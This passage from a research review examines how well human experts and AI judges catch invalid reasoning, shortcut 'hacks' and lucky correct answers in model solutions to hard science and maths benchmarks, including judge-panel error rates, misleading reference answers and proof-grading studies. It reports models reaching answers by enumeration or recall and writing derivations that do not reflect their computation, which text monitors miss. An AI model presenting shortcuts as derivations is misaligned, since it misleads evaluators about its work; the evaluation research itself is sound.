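The physics study cannot show whether false positives become more common as problems get harder, because it covers only one level of difficulty. If the share on HLE is 1.3%, the share on textbook problems could be even lower. Sorting the 79 questions by how many of the three models solved them would give a rough scale of difficulty, but two load-bearing failures are too few to reveal a trend. Testing for one would require the same labels on easier physics problems too.

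## How reliably people and AI judges detect invalid reasoning

Any count of false positives depends on how well human or AI judges recognise invalid reasoning. If they make more mistakes on hard problems than on easy ones, the count could show a false trend with difficulty or hide a real one.

### How often experts agree

Before labelling the HLE physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot study in which six annotators independently read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43.4% on which step contained the first error. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised the last figure to 64.3%. Exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries out an approach and may abandon it, caused the most disagreement.

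Physicists can therefore usually agree that a solution contains an error without agreeing where it is. This is enough to count process errors. False positives are harder to count reliably, because nobody can decide whether the solution's reasoning depends on the faulty step without knowing which step it is.

Experts also agree less on harder problems. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the first three annotators gave the same verdict on 96% of the sound GSM8K solutions and 67% of the flawed ones. Both figures were much lower on the harder Omni-MATH.

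Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs (eight in mathematics, seven in physics and six in chemistry) label 300 competition and HLE solutions. The experts did not know whether an AI judge had flagged a solution. Only one expert read each solution and later reviewed their own labels, so we do not know how often two experts would have disagreed. If they were as consistent as the physicists in the pilot and made mistakes independently, each would be right about 92% of the time, and even a perfect AI judge would appear wrong on about 8% of solutions.

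### The panel of AI judges

The audit used a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, none of which judged its own solutions. The judges did not see the reference answer or whether the model's answer was correct.

A vote helps because individual judges differ in strictness. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. GPT-5.2 was also a little more lenient towards its own solutions, flagging 35% of them compared with 42% of the others'.

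Letting models judge their own solutions would have raised the panel's agreement with the experts from 75.4% to 77.7%, but Ren and colleagues didn't allow it because their main aim was to compare models fairly. They also tried replacing the model that wrote each solution with a weaker judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, which lowered agreement to 72.7%.

The published error rates fit 293 of the 300 expert labels, with these counts:

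| Subject | Hacks according to experts | Hacks the panel found | Clean solutions the panel flagged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45 of 98 | 34 (76%) | 9 of 53 (17%) | 80% |
| Physics | 26 of 98 | 15 (58%) | 7 of 72 (10%) | 82% |
| Chemistry | 32 of 97 | 14 (44%) | 16 of 65 (25%) | 65% |
| All | 103 of 293 | 63 (61%) | 32 of 190 (17%) | 75% |

The panel agreed with the experts 75% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them 65% of the time. In chemistry, such a judge would have agreed 67% of the time, slightly more often than the panel did, because more than half of the panel's flags there were wrong.

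Many of the mistakes happened because a judge accepted text that looked like a derivation without checking it. In one mathematics solution, the model claimed to have shown by exhaustive testing that a number was prime. An earlier version of the judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867. The same version also made the opposite mistake, such as treating an honest error as a fabrication or a complete case analysis as brute-force search.

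#### Are the hack ratios lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues call their hack ratios lower bounds because the panel missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged 32 clean solutions. But at the panel's overall error rates, wrong flags would outnumber missed hacks in any set where fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks.

This threshold is probably too high. The researchers deliberately included many solutions that the earlier judge had flagged, so the sample has unusually many clean solutions that look suspicious. A correction that accounts for this selection is more reliable.

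### Correcting a hack ratio

Let p be the share of solutions that a judge flags. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of those flagged solutions that experts confirm as hacks. The miss rate, m, is the share of unflagged solutions that experts consider hacks. Then:

Estimated hack ratio = PPV × p + m × (1 − p)

The first term removes wrong flags and the second adds missed hacks. This miss rate is a share of the solutions the judge passed, so it is not the same as the 39% of hacks the panel missed.

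Ren and colleagues calculated PPV and m for the earlier judge, whose verdicts they had used to choose the 300 solutions. Gemini alone had assessed all solutions except its own, which Claude assessed. Including extra flagged solutions changes the overall share of hacks in the sample, but should not change the share within the flagged or unflagged group.

In physics, the judge flagged about 13% of solutions by the three models in the sample. PPV was 0.536 and m was 0.167, so:

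0.536 × 0.13 + 0.167 × 0.87 = 0.070 + 0.145 = 0.215

The corrected hack ratio is therefore estimated at about 22%. Two-thirds of the estimated hacks are in solutions the judge passed, and the published rates imply that experts found only about 12 hacks in the 72 such solutions they checked. Because of sampling error in that count alone, the corrected ratio could be anywhere from about 15% to 30%.

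Ren and colleagues report that the correction raises the ratio from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from 21% to about 38% in chemistry. Applying the formula to the published rates for each subject gives only about 33% for both. The difference may arise because the researchers applied the formula to each model separately. Either way, the correction supports their view that the audit undercounts hacks on hard problems.

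### Why step checkers miss shortcuts

A step checker is a model that looks for the first false step in a solution. It can miss a shortcut that contains no false steps.

Suppose a problem asks for the real root of x³ − 2x − 5 = 0 and is meant to test an algebraic method. A model could calculate that the left side is −1 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3, so the root lies between 2 and 3. It could then try 2.5, get 5.625, and keep halving the interval until it had enough decimal places. Every statement would be true, so a step checker should pass the solution, even though the model never used the algebraic method.

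Step checkers also flag many solutions that are not hacks, because an honest derivation can contain a minor slip. In the test by Ren and colleagues, step checking flagged more than half of the clean solutions. A checker's precision, the share of flagged solutions that are hacks, also depends on how many of the solutions it checks are hacks. The 42% precision they report does not match their counts. It would be about right if 31% of the solutions were hacks, but 48% of those in their test were.

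Some step checkers can also learn to accept false steps during training. Math-Shepherd, for example, learned to rate a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the correct final answer. Zheng and colleagues point out that when models reach correct answers through false steps, this training treats those steps as good. They expect this flaw to be worst on hard problems, where such solutions are most common.

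### Showing the judge the reference answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether giving AI judges the correct answer helps them detect invalid reasoning. Eight judges assessed the 237 physics solutions. In one condition, they saw only the problem and the solution. In another, they also saw the reference answer and a warning that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound solutions that the judge passes. Random guessing scores 0.5. Recall alone would be misleading, because one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found 97% of the flawed solutions by flagging almost everything.

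The judges' mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 without the reference answer to 0.796 with it. But nearly all the improvement in finding flawed solutions came from those with wrong answers, which a judge can detect by comparing the two answers. The judges flagged 30 percentage points more of these when they had the reference answer. For the 24 solutions with a correct answer but a process error, the share they flagged fell from about 52% to 44%. The 95% interval for this change is −19.6 to +3.0 points, so the reference answer may have made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped.

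A program that flagged every wrong answer and passed every correct one, without reading any of the reasoning, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on the same solutions. That is well above the judges' average, even though the program would miss all 24 of those errors.

For correct answers alone, the judges' mean balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it. Judges this inaccurate can greatly overstate how many correct answers contain errors. At the average error rates without the reference answer, a judge would flag about 57 of the 154 correct answers (37%), but only about 12 of those 57 would contain an error. The true share of all 154 with an error was 15.6%.

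The strongest judge, Anthropic's Fable 5, did much better: without the reference answer, it found 73% of the flawed solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones across all solutions. The choice of judge can therefore matter more than whether the judge has the reference answer.

#### False reference answers

Yeadon and colleagues tested seven of the judges by leaving each solution unchanged and varying only the answer they presented as correct, to separate the effect of the reference answer from differences between solutions.

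The researchers gave the judges 82 solutions with wrong answers and told them that those answers were correct. The share of solutions the judges flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true reference answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no reference answer.

The judges sometimes overlooked errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact step of the first error without seeing a reference answer. Judges passed the solution in 98 of those cases when shown the false answer, compared with 2 when shown the true one.

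The researchers also did the reverse, pairing 50 sound solutions with a wrong reference answer. The share that the judge flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge reported an error at a step in the middle of the solution, where the reference standard had none.

Wrong reference answers misled even strong judges. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference answer, but only 19% when the researchers told it that the wrong answers were correct.

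A wrong reference answer can mislead a judge even when nobody planted it. Of the 99 HLE physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. A judge that sees such a reference may approve an invalid argument that reaches the same wrong answer, or invent an error in a proper solution. The panel in the audit avoided both risks because it never saw the reference answers.

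### Do judges make more mistakes on hard problems?

A judge often has to redo part of a problem to find a shortcut. In the thallium question, it would have to calculate the metal content of the compounds that the model never considered. Ren and colleagues found that failures to do such work were the main remaining errors in chemistry and physics, and concluded that judges miss hacks on problems beyond their own ability. This would make the measured hack ratio too low on the hardest problems and understate any increase in hacking with difficulty.

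Step checkers also do worse on harder benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues scored them with F1, which here combines a checker's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones and is low if either is low. To be scored correct on a flawed solution, the checker had to find the step with the first error.

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
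| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the strongest checker's score fell the least as problems got harder. The scores do not show whether the checkers missed more errors or rejected more sound solutions.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that as problems got harder, AI verifiers rejected more correct responses, but their ability to recognise incorrect ones showed no consistent trend. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and their own solutions were more often wrong on hard problems. Wrongly rejecting more responses on harder problems would make a rise in invalid reasoning look larger than it is.

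There is weak evidence that judges can check solutions to problems they cannot solve. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything.

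#### How much this could change the trend

False alarms can make hacks look more common on harder tests, even if judges also miss more hacks there. Suppose 10% of solutions are hacks on both an easy and a hard test. On the easy test, a judge finds 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags 2% of the clean solutions, so it reports a hack ratio of 10.8%. On the hard test, it finds only 60% of the hacks but wrongly flags 17% of the clean solutions, so it reports 21.3%, nearly double, although the true ratio is still 10%.

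The audit's experts confirmed many of the hacks, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all of its results on hard problems. The larger gap in the evidence is that none of the 300 solutions came from the easy tier, so nobody has measured how many hacks the judges missed there.

Across all subjects, the earlier judge had a PPV of 0.626 and a miss rate of 0.207. If those rates also applied to textbook problems, correcting for them would raise the easy tier's hack ratio from 2.2% to about 22% and leave the hard tier's near 36%, which would remove most of the difference between the tiers.

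The miss rate is probably much lower on textbook problems, since the judges can easily solve them. Human annotators also found few process errors behind correct answers to grade-school problems. But a small expert sample would be better evidence than either argument. If experts read 100 unflagged solutions from the easy tier and found no hacks, the miss rate there would almost certainly be below 4%.

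The smaller rise in the hack ratio from competition problems to HLE is much less certain. It is only nine percentage points, and a moderate change in the judges' error rates could produce a rise of that size.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

Even a perfect judge can check only the reasoning a model writes down, which often does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Reasoning that does is called faithful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models acknowledged using a hint in the prompt less than 20% of the time.

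Whether a solution is a false positive depends only on its text, so this limitation matters mainly for solution hacking. If a model recalls an answer and then writes a proper derivation, a judge will not detect the hack.

Jia and Mu tested how much a model's written steps influence its answer. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and changed one step, such as replacing a 2 with a 7. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. If it still reached the correct answer, the altered step had not determined the result.

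The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The last figure is probably too high, because human annotators attributed some of those cases to faulty answer scoring. The comparison between MMLU subjects is stronger, because they all had the same format and the same kinds of alteration. The rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, and tended to be higher in subjects where the model was less accurate.

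A Llama model showed a similar pattern, but a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did not show a steady rise. None of the three had more than 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared it with an AI monitor that could read only the text the model had written so far.

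On MMLU questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, well before the monitor could find it in the text. The model kept writing out reasoning after it had effectively settled on an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved more gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was much smaller for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

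Both studies suggest that written reasoning affects the answer more when a problem is hard. If so, models may be more likely on easy problems to recall the answer without saying so and then write a tidy derivation. An audit of the text would miss those cases, so it could exaggerate how much more often models take shortcuts on hard problems.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports more unfaithful reasoning on very easy and very hard problems than on those of medium difficulty. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the rate was 18% for easy problems and 38% for hard ones. Models justified answers after the fact on easy problems, and skipped steps or contradicted themselves on hard ones. An expert or an AI judge has a chance of finding skipped steps and contradictions because they are visible in the text, but a plausible justification written after the fact is much harder to detect.

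Reading the hidden chain of thought, when it is available, might help detect invalid reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that internal reasoning traces may be more faithful than the output a user sees. It also notes that a model that appears faithful can still be hard to monitor if it leaves out important factors.

### Formal proof checking

The strictest way to test a mathematical argument is to write it as a formal proof in a language such as Lean and have a program check it. The standard for passing doesn't depend on how convincing the argument sounds or how hard the problem is.

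A search up to n = 20 finds five values of n for which 2ⁿ − 7 is a perfect square. The proof checker Lean could confirm these values, but it would not accept the search as a proof that there are no others. An AI judge might overlook this gap.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. For the problem about Turbo the snail, that means defining the board, the monsters, what Turbo remembers and what counts as a strategy. A valid proof of the wrong statement would not be evidence about the answer. When translating an existing solution into Lean, the translator may also fill a gap that the model left. The formal proof then shows that the answer is right, but not that the original solution was valid. Failure to produce a formal proof does not show that an argument is invalid, since a sound argument may be hard to translate.

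Formal checking also misses some shortcuts. A proof checker such as Lean does not test whether the model used the intended method, so it could verify the six consecutive primes even though Ren and colleagues treat the search for them as a hack. In physics and chemistry, Lean could check the algebra once someone had written down the equations, but not whether the equations describe the real system.

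## Experiments that forbid shortcuts, alter the problem or demand a proof

Human and AI judges both make mistakes, so researchers have also tested for shortcuts by removing them. If shortcuts produce part of a model's score, the score should fall when they no longer work or earn credit.

If a model validly solves a share s of the problems and gets a share g of the rest right through shortcuts, its final-answer accuracy is s + (1 − s)g. Blocking the shortcuts should lower its accuracy to s. Suppose g is 10% on both an easy test and a hard one. If the model validly solves 90% of the easy test, its accuracy there should fall from 91% to 90%. If it validly solves 30% of the hard test, its accuracy there should fall from 37% to 30%.

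This assumes that blocking shortcuts leaves s unchanged. A model might respond by writing out a derivation it could have given all along, which would raise s, or the new conditions might interfere with valid solutions, which would lower s. A drop in accuracy alone therefore does not show how much of the original score came from shortcuts.

### Forbidding shortcuts

Ren and colleagues gave competition and HLE problems to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, first with the ordinary prompt from their audit and then with four stricter ones:

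- The ban-list prompt names the forbidden shortcuts, such as plugging in candidate numbers or extrapolating from small cases.
- The necessity prompt gives no credit unless the reasoning proves that the answer is the only possible one.
- The guardrail prompt explains the grading rule but allows enumeration where that is the intended method, as long as the model shows that its search is complete.
- The pre-commit prompt makes the model name the principle under test and its planned derivation before it starts. Afterwards, it has to label each key step as derived or guessed.

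All four let the model abstain by stating that it cannot solve the problem rigorously. Ren and colleagues thought that a model without this option might hide its shortcuts instead of admitting defeat. The audit's panel of AI judges then assessed 1,008 solutions for each prompt:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Hack ratio | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
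| Ban-list | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

Under the first three strict prompts, accuracy fell and derivation-adjusted accuracy hardly changed. Derivation-adjusted accuracy should have risen if the models had been able to derive the answers they reached by shortcuts. With the ban-list, for example, accuracy dropped by 3.2 points and derivation-adjusted accuracy rose by 0.1, so the whole net loss came from answers that the judges would have flagged.

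Ren and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the pre-commit prompt, but on weaker evidence. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points. Correct answers that the judges flagged contributed 6.8 points without the prompt and 2.0 points with it, so shortcuts account for 4.8 points of the fall. The other 3.4 points came from solutions that the judges would have accepted.

#### Do strict prompts suppress honest solutions?

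The pre-commit prompt may have stopped models from giving valid solutions that they could have found. The results for each model support this explanation, at least for Claude Opus 4.7:

| Model | Adjusted accuracy, ordinary | Adjusted accuracy, ban-list | Adjusted accuracy, pre-commit | Abstentions, pre-commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 17.0% | 18.5% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 44.3% | 33.0% | 23.5% |
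| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 43.2% | 42.6% | 10.4% |

Claude accounts for most of the overall fall in derivation-adjusted accuracy. The ban-list forbids much the same shortcuts as the pre-commit prompt, yet Claude gave more acceptable solutions under the ban-list than under the ordinary prompt. Claude could therefore produce at least some of the derivations it failed to give under the pre-commit prompt.

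Claude's abstentions were also badly targeted. Its accuracy on the remaining problems fell from 51.0% to about 45.5%, when it should have risen if Claude had mostly abstained on problems it could not solve. Having to choose a method in advance may have been part of the difficulty, since solving a hard problem often means trying one approach and switching to another.

In physics, the pre-commit prompt lowered accuracy from 28.1% to 21.2% and derivation-adjusted accuracy from 26.7% to 20.9%. The judges would have accepted nearly all of the lost answers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this drop and warn that an overly strict prompt can suppress honest solving.

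The judges miss about two-fifths of the hacks that experts find, so some of the "valid" solutions that disappeared may also have been shortcuts. But a model told how its work will be graded might present a shortcut as a derivation, which would inflate adjusted accuracy under the strict prompts. The experts labelled only solutions to the ordinary prompt, so the judges' error rates on the other prompts are unknown.

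#### Competition problems and HLE

On competition problems, banning shortcuts sometimes led to more valid solutions. The necessity prompt raised derivation-adjusted accuracy in mathematics from 51.9% to 56.2%. In chemistry, the ban-list and guardrail prompts each raised it from 52.4% to 64.3%, but this was an increase from 22 to 27 out of only 42 solutions.

Ren and colleagues report that derivation-adjusted accuracy stayed flat on HLE. Models therefore seem to take shortcuts on some competition problems they could have solved by derivation, but to be mostly unable to derive the answers on HLE when they can't use a shortcut. A shortcut on a competition problem is thus weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill than one on HLE.

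Some evidence also suggests that accuracy falls most on hard problems. Across all mathematics problems, the pre-commit prompt lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 44.0%. On a subset that Ren and colleagues call challenging, the strongest prompt lowered it from 50.6% to 37.3%. But derivation-adjusted accuracy on that subset also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so nearly half of the loss was in solutions the judges would have accepted. Ren and colleagues do not explain how they chose the subset.

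### Altering the problem

A lucky answer often depends on the details of the question. In an example from Mang and colleagues, a point goes through six rounds of the same three steps: reflect it in the x-axis, move it up by 2, then reflect it in the y-axis. The task is to find the starting point from the final position. A model undid only two rounds, mislabelled them as six and still got the right answer, because every two rounds return a point to where it was. With five rounds, the same mistake would have given the wrong answer.

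*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made changes of this kind systematically. The researchers took 279 problems from level 5, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and had twelve graduate students with strong mathematical backgrounds write two new versions of each. The simple version can be solved by the same method as the original. The hard version looks almost the same, but the original method no longer works and the problem needs deeper mathematics. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a memorised answer earns no credit.

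| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The best-known result is that o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design shows what such an experiment can and cannot establish.

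The simple versions are the better test of recall. A model that had memorised the original answers should do worse when the answers change, but o1-mini did slightly better. Memorised answers therefore cannot explain much of its score on the originals.

The results of MetaMath-13B, a small model trained for mathematics, illustrate recall. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set, but only 5.2% of those from the test set. On the simple versions, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the details changed.

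The drop on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret because those problems are meant to be harder, so even a model that always reasoned validly would probably solve fewer of them. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at errors on hard versions where the model had solved an easier version. They read 20 such errors per model and attributed 8 of o1-mini's (40%) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation.

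In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the second presenter must also be in the middle. This is true in a third of the cases where the three sit consecutively, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts, it got the problem right half the time.

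An error like this does not make the model's solution to the original problem a false positive, because counting the consecutive triples is a valid method there, even if the model has memorized it. The hard versions test whether a model notices that a familiar method no longer applies. Failing to notice this is a different weakness from reaching a correct answer without an argument.

In some of the hard versions, the annotators blocked a shortcut by making certain numbers so large that a model could no longer work through every case and had to find a general formula. Huang and colleagues also barred the models from running code, because a brute-force search program would have solved many of the problems. The overall score reflects these changes and others, so it does not isolate the effect of blocking enumeration.

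### Removing the answer options

Researchers can remove an obvious shortcut from multiple-choice questions by deleting the options. Accuracy should then fall most on hard tests, where models have to guess more of the answers.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a practical way to test models without answer options. The model under test sees only the question and writes its own answer, which a second model compares with the reference. The paper reports that multiple-choice scores agree poorly with human grading, and that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks when shown only the options.

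The rankings of several models changed significantly when they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list of options. Blind guessing cannot explain this well, because if every model had the same chance of a lucky guess, removing the options would lower weak models' scores more but leave the order the same. Some models must therefore benefit more from the options than others, perhaps because they are better at spotting implausible ones. Comparing the two formats at several levels of difficulty would show whether this benefit grows on harder questions.

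When a model's score drops after the answer options are removed, not every lost point was a false positive, because ruling out the wrong options can be a valid argument for the one that remains.

Removing the options doesn't always make an answer hard to guess, either. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents IneqMath, a set of 200 new olympiad-level problems. In 104 of them, the model chooses the relation between two expressions from six options. In the other 96, it has to find the best possible constant in an inequality, without options. On average, the models were more accurate on the open problems (47.4%) than on the multiple-choice ones (39.0%), although a random guess is right about one time in six on the multiple-choice problems and almost never on the open ones.

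The problems in the two groups are different, so the multiple-choice ones may simply be harder. But a constant can also be surprisingly easy to guess. One of the paper's training problems asks for the largest number that this expression never falls below, for any real a, b and c:

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²)

The expression is symmetric in the three variables, so a natural first step is to set them equal. With a = b = c = ½, each square root is about 0.707 and the total is 3√2/2, or about 2.12. This is the correct answer, but trying equal values does not show whether unequal values could give a smaller total.

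A proof can treat the three square roots as the lengths of the arrows (a, 1 − b), (b, 1 − c) and (c, 1 − a). Laid end to end, the arrows are at least as long in total as the straight line from start to finish. If x = a + b + c, that line has length √(x² + (3 − x)²), which has a minimum of 3√2/2 at x = 3/2. A program that checks only the constant gives the same credit to the guess and the proof.

### Demanding a proof

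Sheng and colleagues therefore had AI judges check the reasoning as well. Four judges looked for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing steps, approximations used in place of exact values, and miscalculations. A solution passed only if its answer was correct and none of the four judges objected. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published scores, with the share of solutions that passed in place of s:

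| Model | Correct answers | Passed every check | Share of correct answers rejected | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% | 59% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 5.0% | 90% | 47% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 14% | 1% |

Grok 3 mini ranks first among these models by correct answers and o3 ranks second to last, but o3 ranks first by solutions that passed. So demanding a proof lowers some models' scores more than others'.

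The scores also depend on a limit of 10,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely reached an answer within that limit. In a separate test on 40 of the problems, 43% of its solutions passed. With a higher limit, o3's pass rate levelled off at around 31%. The pass rate for o1 stayed at 8.0% when the limit rose from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens, so the limit does not explain o1's poor result.

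An implied g of 59% or 70% is far too high for blind guessing. Setting the variables equal may be a very reliable shortcut on these problems. Many of the rejected solutions may also contain most of a valid argument, because one missing step was enough to fail. The judges found missing steps in 85% of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, and found conclusions drawn from examples in 60%. On a hand-labelled set, the judges agreed with people between 71% and 96% of the time, depending on the type of flaw.

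#### Human graders

In two studies from 2025, people graded the arguments. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 455 problems from the IMO shortlists, from which each year's olympiad problems are chosen, and seven evaluators read the solutions. On problems with a definite final answer, DeepSeek-R1 got the answer right 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. For o3-mini, 48.3% of answers were right, and 14.3% of those came with a fully correct solution.

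These percentages probably come from few solutions, since most shortlist problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. For example, 30.8% of o1's answers were right, and 12.5% of those had fully correct solutions, which would fit 8 right answers out of 26 and one fully correct solution among the 8. "Fully correct" also excludes solutions that the evaluators called partially correct, which contained some of the essential steps.

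*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their national selections, graded 5,062 proofs. For 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark that normally checks only final answers, the researchers kept only solutions with a correct answer and had the judges grade the reasoning. Requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

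This is close to a direct measurement of the false-positive share, and the graders were fairly consistent. When two of them read the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. However, the researchers had each model retry a problem until its answer was correct. Repeated attempts make a lucky answer more likely, so the share might be lower for a single attempt.

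Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a lower share of rejected answers than o3 on IneqMath (14% against 43%), though it answered only 14 problems correctly there. The agreement between human graders and AI judges is some evidence that the two models really differ.

The studies do not show how much of the difference between 8% and 100% comes from problem difficulty. Shortlist problems are generally harder than final-answer benchmark problems, but Mahdavi and colleagues also tested weaker models. Judges in the Open Proof Corpus could also excuse minor omissions, under guidelines written to prevent overly strict grading.

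#### Failing to prove and answering without a proof

A low score on a proof benchmark often has causes other than false positives. A model that gives a wrong answer fails the proof check without producing a false positive. Comparing an answer score on one set of problems with a proof score on another therefore cannot measure the false-positive share.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) presents IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad benchmarks. It explains that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it, so IMO-Bench supplements its short-answer benchmark with 60 proof problems. These test whether a model can construct an argument, but a model could score lower on them than on the short-answer problems simply because they are harder.

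*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 problems that ask only for proofs, so a model has no answer to guess. The best model, a 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved no more than 60% of them, and some models proved fewer than 20%. In one failure, Gemini had to prove that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. It argued that a straight line is the shortest path between two points, which is essentially the statement it had to prove.

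Some of the other failures may not have come from invalid reasoning. The instructions for the geometry problems banned coordinates because turning a figure into algebra would have made the problems easier. Coordinates are a valid method, so a model that can solve a problem only with them fails because it lacks the intended skill.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests 24 models on proofs in a simple formal language. Its proof checker tolerates small slips in notation and finds the first real error. The paper reports that leading models often plan proofs surprisingly well but carry them out unreliably. Models often write a false step that they would reject if they saw it on its own.

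Formal proofs of this kind also require a different skill from competition mathematics. According to Arkoudas and Batzoglou, o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME but wrote correct proofs for only 6% of one group of their logic problems, compared with 22% for o3. This does not mean that o4-mini's AIME answers lacked valid reasoning, since someone would have to read those solutions to find out.

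### Rewarding the reasoning

The experiments so far test models after training. Mang and colleagues instead changed the training. They first examined where false positives come from in a small Qwen model that had been rewarded only for correct answers, and were particularly interested in miracle steps, the unjustified jumps to a correct expression.

#### Memory or guesswork?

When the model had to answer without written reasoning, its 64 most likely outputs included the correct answer for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step and 63% of those where it had produced another type of false positive. This fits the idea that the model already has the answer available and jumps to it when its derivation fails. The comparison may rest on few cases, though, because the hand-labelled sample contained only 21 miracle steps.

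Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely contributor because the other explanations seem insufficient. The competition problems are hard for the model, which solved fewer than 20% of them in a single attempt even with written reasoning. Blind guessing would rarely work on AIME, where 64 different guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. The model also found the answer about as often on OlympiadBench, whose answers include formulas and functions and should be harder to guess.

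Their examples suggest that informed guessing also plays a part. For one problem from the 2024 AIME, the candidates included the correct answer, 809, along with 1012, 675, 506 and 404. These are close to two-fifths, a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2024. Competition problems often use the year as one of their numbers, so the model may have been trying simple fractions of it. Mang and colleagues accept that the link between miracle steps and memorisation is only a correlation.

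#### The effect of a different reward

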